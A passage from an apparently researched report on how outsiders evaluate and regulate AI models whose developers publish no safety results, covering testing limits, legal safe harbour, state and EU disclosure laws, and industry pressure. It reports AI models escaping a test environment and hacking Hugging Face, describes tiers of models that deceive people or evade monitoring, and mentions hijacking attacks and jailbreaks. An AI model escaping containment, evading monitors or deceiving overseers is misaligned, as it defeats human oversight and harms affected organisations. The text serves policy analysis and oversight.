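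Even so, three people could not test everything, so they would have to choose. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 Chinese releases over less than six years, an average of about 12 a month from nine companies alone. AISI picked models that might be the most capable open-weight ones in cybersecurity. A team could also choose by usage, which would include V4.1 Flash, the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release. A sensible team would use both rules, because a mediocre model with millions of users can also do a lot of harm.

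The proposal doesn't appear to have produced a team that covers every undocumented release. The researchers who made it were already evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, and other groups now do parts of the job. The closest thing to a permanent effort is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) calls China's first third-party monitor of frontier AI risks. The platform compares leading models from several countries on the same tests of dangerous abilities and safety. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

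A standing platform can apply the same tests to each new model without persuading its developer to take part. Readers can then follow changes over time and compare companies that publish nothing. Artificial Analysis does something similar for refusals, updating a leaderboard as new models appear. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a new tracker of models working as agents showed large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst.

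Developers soon learn which tests these platforms use, and Superagent's results suggest that a high score on familiar tests can hide serious weaknesses. A monitor is good at showing which models deserve a closer look, so the small team could spend its time on those.

### What outsiders cannot recover

Some evidence stays out of reach however skilled the tester is.

| Missing evidence | Why it matters | Closest substitute |
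|---|---|---|
| A hosted model without its safeguards | Refusals may conceal dangerous abilities | Jailbreaks, which give a minimum estimate |
| Training data | The model may have seen the test questions | Private or newly written tests |
| Internal use | Staff may run a stronger or less restricted version | Little beyond what staff or the company choose to reveal |
| Incident records | Tests can't show how often customers have met a problem | Public reports, which probably miss most incidents |
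| The release decision | The company may have ignored its own bad results | None without documents or witnesses |

Axios reports that Graphistry's researchers suggested Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 illegally on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Similar answers from the three models could raise that suspicion, but probably only Z.ai's training records could confirm it or rule it out.

A tester can sometimes approximate a system without knowing exactly how it works. OpenAI doesn't reveal exactly how its Pro models choose among several lines of reasoning, but an outsider could ask the ordinary model the same question many times, have it summarise its reasoning each time, and let another copy choose the best answer. If this greatly raised scores on a biology test, the lack of separate results for Pro would look more serious. A small rise or none would be only weak reassurance, because OpenAI's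 own method might work better.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often means doing things that its terms of use forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warned that companies could suspend researchers' accounts or take legal action against them. In the United States, researchers worry particularly about laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing technical protections. Even without a lawsuit, losing an account halfway through can ruin a study, and that risk may discourage people from starting one.

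Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by their requests, so they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that researchers should have a fair appeal if the company closes their accounts.

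A promise not to sue researchers seems easy to justify, because the company could still sue people who steal data or cause harm. A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to justify, because attackers would call themselves researchers to get the same protection. Having an independent body approve researchers solves much of this problem, although it favours people at well-known institutions unless the body also accepts independent researchers.

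A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies that cover more than ordinary security bugs, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. The centre is the most useful of these proposals for undocumented models, because the same attack may work on models from several companies. A tester who reports it only to the developer that has published nothing may get no reply, while the other companies remain unaware.

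These protections depend on the company agreeing to them, and a developer that publishes nothing may not. Open weights avoid part of the problem because a tester who runs a private copy has no account to suspend. The tester still has to respect the licence and the law, and shouldn't try attacks on real systems without their owners' permission. Simulated networks such as AISI's are safer. A group that plans to test a hosted model should get legal advice first and save its results as it goes, in case it loses access.

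### The interests of the testers

A tester that takes no money from the developer may still benefit from a bad result. The American government has reason to portray Chinese models as weak or unsafe. In its comparison, CAISI tested the abilities of American models with their system-level safeguards off, and their refusals with those safeguards on. Each setting is reasonable for what it measures. But customers can't buy a version of Opus 4.8 that has both the abilities measured without safeguards and the refusals measured with them, so a reader who combines the two sets of results will get too favourable a picture of the American product.

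CAISI discloses this, and there are good signs that it treated GLM-5.2 fairly. It used the prompt that raised the model's mathematics scores, and it published findings favorable to Z.ai. For instance, none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. AISI's separate tests also support CAISI's conclusion about the model's cyber ability. But the two institutes work together and belong to allied governments, so their agreement is less independent than agreement between an American and a Chinese institute would be.

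Fasano and colleagues found that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's. The finding about GLM-5.3 may well be right, but someone other than Anthropic should repeat the comparison. CAISI had already examined GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic alone for that part.

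Companies that sell protection have a similar interest in finding models unsafe without it. Ubicloud published Superagent's study with an argument for adding guardrails. The study suggests that guardrails explain most of Claude's advantage, but presents this as an interpretation. It compared Claude as Anthropic serves it with models that probably had much less protection, so the cause could be the guardrails, the training or both. Separating these would require running the same attacks on one open-weight model with and without the guardrails.

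Favourable findings need the closest checking when they come from a paid evaluator, and unfavourable ones when they come from a competitor, a rival government or a seller of safeguards. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking is more convincing because it didn't suit the American government. Anthropic's figures on GLM-5.3 would carry more weight if a tester with nothing to sell obtained them too.

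## What the law requires developers to publish and have checked

Outside tests of a model can't reveal its developer's risk assessments, incident records or reasons for releasing it. Several laws require some developers to disclose part of this information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

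MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. Someone who understands California's law therefore needs to learn only a few differences to understand the other two.

### Which developers and models the laws cover

Coverage under the state laws depends first on the computing power used in training. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including any later training by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer, which has many more duties, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including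 those of its affiliates. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate a model below it.

Companies rarely publish the number of operations, but outsiders can often estimate it for an open-weight model. The usual approximation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. The table shows this estimate for three imaginary models.

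| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over the EU threshold? | Over the state threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 60 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many large open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so a model with 750 billion total parameters could belong in the top row. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal, and it can't be made for a hosted model whose maker reveals neither number. None of the thresholds measures what a model can do, so a developer that trains a dangerous model efficiently may have no obligations under the state laws.

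SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, which they often can't do at present.

### What a covered developer owes

The New York column comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The duties apply to large frontier developers or, in the EU, to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

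| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |
| Officials only | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Full framework, full model report and incident reports |
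| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluators | Company discloses how far they were involved | The same | Annual independent audit from 2028 | The Code requires them, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

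The state laws require two kinds of report. Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It lists the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company, so a report with only this information contains no safety findings. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card that includes all this satisfies these requirements.

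The deadline is an improvement on the voluntary commitments. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold, Google could not lawfully have published the model card weeks after release. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1, that it was "not a frontier model", would now depend on a compute threshold in the statute, though outsiders would still need OpenAI to tell them how much compute it used to train the model.

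SB 53 requires much less than a good safety report contains. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law doesn't entitle a business worried about prompt injection, or a school worried about advice on self-harm, to any information about those risks. Even for catastrophic risks, it requires summaries and doesn't mention the number of trials, the elicitation method, the human baseline or the result that would have stopped the release.

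A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

In all three states, the penalties for missing reports apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and skips the basic report breaks the law, but the attorney general can't fine it under the penalty clause.

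The public sees little of what goes to officials. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and so are the summaries of risks from internal use that developers must normally submit every three months. The states will publish anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will help anyone taking an inventory because it shows which developers accept that the law applies to them. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, so New York may eventually require more than the statute does now.

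### Illinois's annual audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

A large company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving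 the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

This is an audit in the full sense, but it checks whether the company complied with the law. An auditor can report that a developer ignored its threshold for biological weapons, but can't fail the developer for setting that threshold too high.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy for the same reasons as the public one. Giving the attorney general the full text would have been better.

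### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model (including with adversarial testing), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show the Commission's AI Office that they comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code, as quoted by METR (2025), defines as one that "goes beyond best practice".

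A signatory gives the AI Office a full model report around the time it puts the model on the European market. It must publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company makes that judgement first. The AI Office may therefore have a thorough report on a model when European customers can find almost nothing.

The Code has stronger rules on testing before release than the state laws do. A signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched for evaluators and found none. OpenAI uses softer language in its published summary of how it meets the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, writing that it "may" seek input from outside experts and that this "may include" independent evaluators.

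### Three developers under the rules

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company, is American, earns $2 billion a year and hosts Alder-1, which it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Alder falls under all four laws. California already requires it to have a public framework, publish a safety report by launch day, send officials summaries of risks from internal use and report critical incidents. From January it must also file statements in New York and Illinois, and in 2028 it must hire an auditor.

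Alder could avoid publishing a report in two ways. A model that only its own staff use is not "deployed", so Alder doesn't have to publish a report on it, however capable it is. Alder also decides in its own framework how much it must modify a model before a new report is due. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro two months after SB 53 took effect. If Pro is only GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computation per answer, OpenAI can argue that it was neither new nor substantially modified. The statute doesn't settle whether extra computation counts as a modification.

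**A Chinese company that publishes open weights.** On paper, a Chinese developer above the thresholds owes the same reports as Alder, because none of the state laws mentions a developer's nationality. "Deploying" a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly includes publishing its weights. The RAISE Act applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York.

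It is more likely to fall below them, because many Chinese models use few parameters per token. Some specialised AI companies may also earn too little revenue for the fuller duties to apply, though Alibaba earns enough. DeepSeek is a harder case because its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and revenues of companies under common control count together.

Even if the law applies, a state would have to establish its courts' authority over a company that may have no office or assets there. It can't require a report from the American firms that host the model instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. A New York bank could therefore run a Chinese model on an American company's servers while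 no company within reach of the state's courts is required to publish a report.

The EU's lower threshold covers more open-weight models. The AI Act exempts these models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

If a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²² to train it to write legal documents, the result is arguably a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and the start-up itself has used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

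Illinois's definition leaves those words out. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, without specifying whose computing power counts. Read literally, it could include the start-up. That reading would make thousands of small firms frontier developers, which the legislators probably didn't intend. This matters little for now, because the start-up would have to produce only the basic report and could not be fined for omitting it.

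Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The start-up would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach that threshold, so no one has to publish safety results for the altered version, even if the retraining weakened its refusals. A customer would have to ask the start-up for them.

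### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-6 Astra

SB 53's most demanding rule requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times that year, with the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

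OpenAI has two frameworks. The "High" and "Critical" ratings in its system cards come from the older one, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For every category except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. None of the three system cards gives a tier for any category.

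The complaint relies on two parts of the statute. One requires large developers to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks. The other requires them to publish summaries of the risk assessments done under those frameworks, including the results. OpenAI also states in its framework that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

The omission matters little for cyberattacks. The top tier is worded almost the same as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", so readers can work out the tier. For loss of control, they have no equivalent rating to work from, because the Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement but has no general category for this risk.

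The missing tier would have shown whether Astra had reached Tier 2, an obvious question because OpenAI had disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. The company said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

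The framework's wording gives OpenAI some defence. In it, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for self-improvement. It promises details of assessments but never explicitly promises to publish a tier number. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence at launch, reporting, for example, that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

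But OpenAI also writes that it reviews the tiers in every category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Either it did this for Astra and had a result to summarise, or it didn't and may have breached its duty to follow its framework. The Midas Project therefore seems to have the better argument on loss of control, though a court could reasonably find that scattered results in a long system card were enough. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with a sentence in the card giving the tier or explaining why there was none.

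This was the group's second complaint of this kind. In February it had argued that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). No official finding on either complaint appears to be public.

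### Enforcement so far

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

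The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions. The law therefore mostly requires developers to report disasters, although reports of near misses would be more useful for preventing them.

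OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require monitoring for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models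 without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety.

Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and doesn't depend on it. The lawsuit shows that California will pursue an AI developer over safety, but it is weak evidence that the state will pursue one over a missing report. No penalty under SB 53 has become public in the law's first 11 months.

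The EU's AI Office has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and no such fine appears to be public. It can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. Much of its contact with companies is confidential, so it may have taken other steps that aren't public.

### Chinese rules

Chinese developers publish few safety results, even though China regulates AI heavily. Its binding rules mostly concern what a service shows the public and how people use it. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must register it and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content.

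The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. Among other things, the company must show that its service refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. This tests how the finished service behaves, but not whether the underlying model could plan a cyberattack or solve problems in a weapons laboratory once someone has removed the refusals. The measures also exclude research and development that doesn't serve the public in China. The results go to regulators, who publish lists of registered services without the test scores.

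A developer can therefore comply fully with these rules and have no results on dangerous capabilities, or have results and keep them private.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses the subject more directly. The September 2025 version added more on catastrophic risks, including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. It also discusses how to grade risks and how flaws in open models spread to products built on them. The framework gives companies a reason to assess these dangers and officials a basis for later rules, but it is guidance without penalties and doesn't require a public report for each model. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek goes further by promising to publish a statement of results with every general-purpose model.

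### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach. It argues that a government may lock in bad rules by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. The report therefore supports letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Legislators can use that evidence to write better rules later.

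Several contributors have since changed jobs. One now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works for OpenAI. The report discloses this, and its argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but readers should know about these ties to the regulator and the regulated companies.

One objection is that companies can publish more documents without making anything safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that under SB 53 companies choose their own rules and then only have to follow them. That gives them a reason to promise little. Companies can also dispute what a precise promise covers. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, against deploying any model that lied more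 than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model for programming.

Under SB 53, the same decision could cost a large developer up to $1 million. A lawyer would therefore probably advise the company to remove the number. Phrases such as "exploratory" and "where appropriate and practicable" in OpenAI's framework already make a violation harder to prove. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

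The state fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to such a company than a state fine.

Still, the publishing requirement has already been of some use. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had to publish a framework and could then be held to it. In 2025, critics of a missing report could only complain that the developer had broken a voluntary promise. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects certain employees who report violations. These provisions make it riskier for a developer to publish a reassuring report that its staff know is wrong.

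Verification is the weaker half of California's "trust but verify" model. SB 53 gives officials summaries and incident reports, but it requires no audit and creates no body with the staff and authority to test models. Attorney General Bonta could demand documents about the Hugging Face incident only because his office has general investigative powers. Verification is stronger in Illinois and the EU. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to become better at evaluation and make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents.

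Another objection to audits is that too few people are qualified to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this objection to an OpenAI policy blueprint that also calls for outside audits. It argued that the plan depends on evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors that don't yet exist and would take years to build.

Auditors are scarce, but Illinois needs few audits because probably no more than a dozen or so companies meet both thresholds. Much of the work also consists of checking records, interviewing staff and comparing decisions with written policy, which ordinary audit firms can do with help from a few specialists. Audit quality is the bigger worry, because Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but nobody has settled what those are for frontier AI, and the state doesn't license auditors. The statute also doesn't make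 clear whether its ban on financial interests rules out evaluators that already earn fees from the developer they would audit. If it does, the pool of auditors could shrink.

On balance, there is a good case for disclosure laws, mostly because they cost little and make other kinds of scrutiny possible, but they should not be relied on alone. A company that badly wants to release a model can still do so, because it writes its own framework, prepares its own summary and can easily afford the fine.

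### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but failed to pass one, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so state AI laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

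Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 the administration was promoting a framework for companies to regulate themselves, while the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly widening an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. MultiState reports that OpenAI instead supports using the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

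The state laws already defer to the federal government in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for models built for the armed forces. California and New York can let companies meet their duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

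## How a silent developer can be held to account outside the law

The law may not require a company to produce a safety report, or the company may decide that it can afford the fine. But it still depends on its staff, customers, investors and the companies that host its models. All of them can ask what it found when it tested a model, and some can refuse to deal with it until it answers.

### Who can apply pressure

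Journalists can put a specific question to a company, set a deadline and report if it doesn't reply. Sometimes they also learn what the company has kept to itself. The public knows about DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluation of 2025 because unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post about it, as Chang and Hsiao recount. But the evaluation's scope, timing and results never became public.

Employees know more than reporters do. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in February 2026 some of the researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week and warned of the risks. A resignation gives outsiders a good reason to ask questions, though it doesn't replace test results, and the employee has to give up a job to raise the concern. Of the nine leading developers covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only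 Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Miles Brundage expects large companies to demand audits before they build important processes on a model, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. But public examples of a business rejecting a model because it had no safety report are hard to find. DeepSeek had published very little about safety by October 2026. AsiaOne reported that customers still ran about 33.6 trillion tokens through its V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter in the week after its release, more than through any other model there.

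Governments are also large customers and can act quickly. In early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. They were worried about how the app handled data, so a report on dangerous capabilities would not have changed their minds. If a government made such a report a condition of purchase, the developer could provide one to win the contract.

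Companies that host open-weight models can test them and tell customers the results, as Ubicloud did when it published Superagent's study. A host could also show "no safety report found" beside a model's price and speed, which would take almost no effort. Refusing to host the model would be a much bigger step, and it would have limited effect because other hosts and private users could still run their copies.

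#### Insurers and investors

Insurers have forced safety testing on other industries. Fortune (2025) cites UL, a laboratory that grew out of the insurance business to test electrical appliances, and the crash tests that car insurers developed. The start-up AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to repeat this with AI agents. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and bases the price and availability of cover on the results. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy this way. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

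AIUC earns money from the companies it certifies, as credit-rating agencies did from the issuers of debt they overrated before the 2008 financial crisis. It has more reason to be careful than those agencies had, because insurance claims on a certified agent would cost it money. AIUC also helps to fund Brundage's institute, so two of the most vocal advocates of insurance-driven audits are financially connected.

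Most of the insurance industry seems to be moving away from covering AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for a safety report. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build a working market.

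Investors can obtain candid statements that customers never see. When Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Securities law requires a company to describe such risks when it sells shares to the public, but a company that stays private can avoid this. DeepSeek's owners may have other priorities anyway. The company is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of an AI conference in Shanghai.

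### How the AI Safety Index works

Graders compare companies publicly to draw attention to those that stay silent. The best-known safety grade comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, from Summer 2026, used 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
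| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds, safeguards, who decides |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future AI, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, policy positions |

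The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally regardless of how many indicators it has.

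| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
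| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment and criticised its Grok model for producing sexual images of children.

Small differences in these scores mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02. If five experts graded each domain, one expert raising one domain grade from C to C+ would add 0.01 to a company's total. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+, and one would have closed the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute also added two indicators, on incidents and military use, to the current-harms domain, which may account for part of any change since winter.

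#### Disclosure or safety?

The Index is good evidence of what a company has promised in public, who has tested its models and whether its policies have changed since the last edition, but much weaker evidence of how safe the models are. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice.

The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so a company that publishes little can get a low grade even if its models do well on current harms. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company, gets an A+ for current harms but publishes so little that the experts give it an F in the other five domains. Its score would be 4.3 ÷ 6, or 0.72, which is a D-. A rival with an F for current harms and an A+ in everything else would score 3.58, a B+. No real company's scores are so uneven, but Meta came fourth for a similar reason.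 Z.ai and Alibaba both did better than Meta on current harms, but Meta overtook them on its framework, testing and governance.

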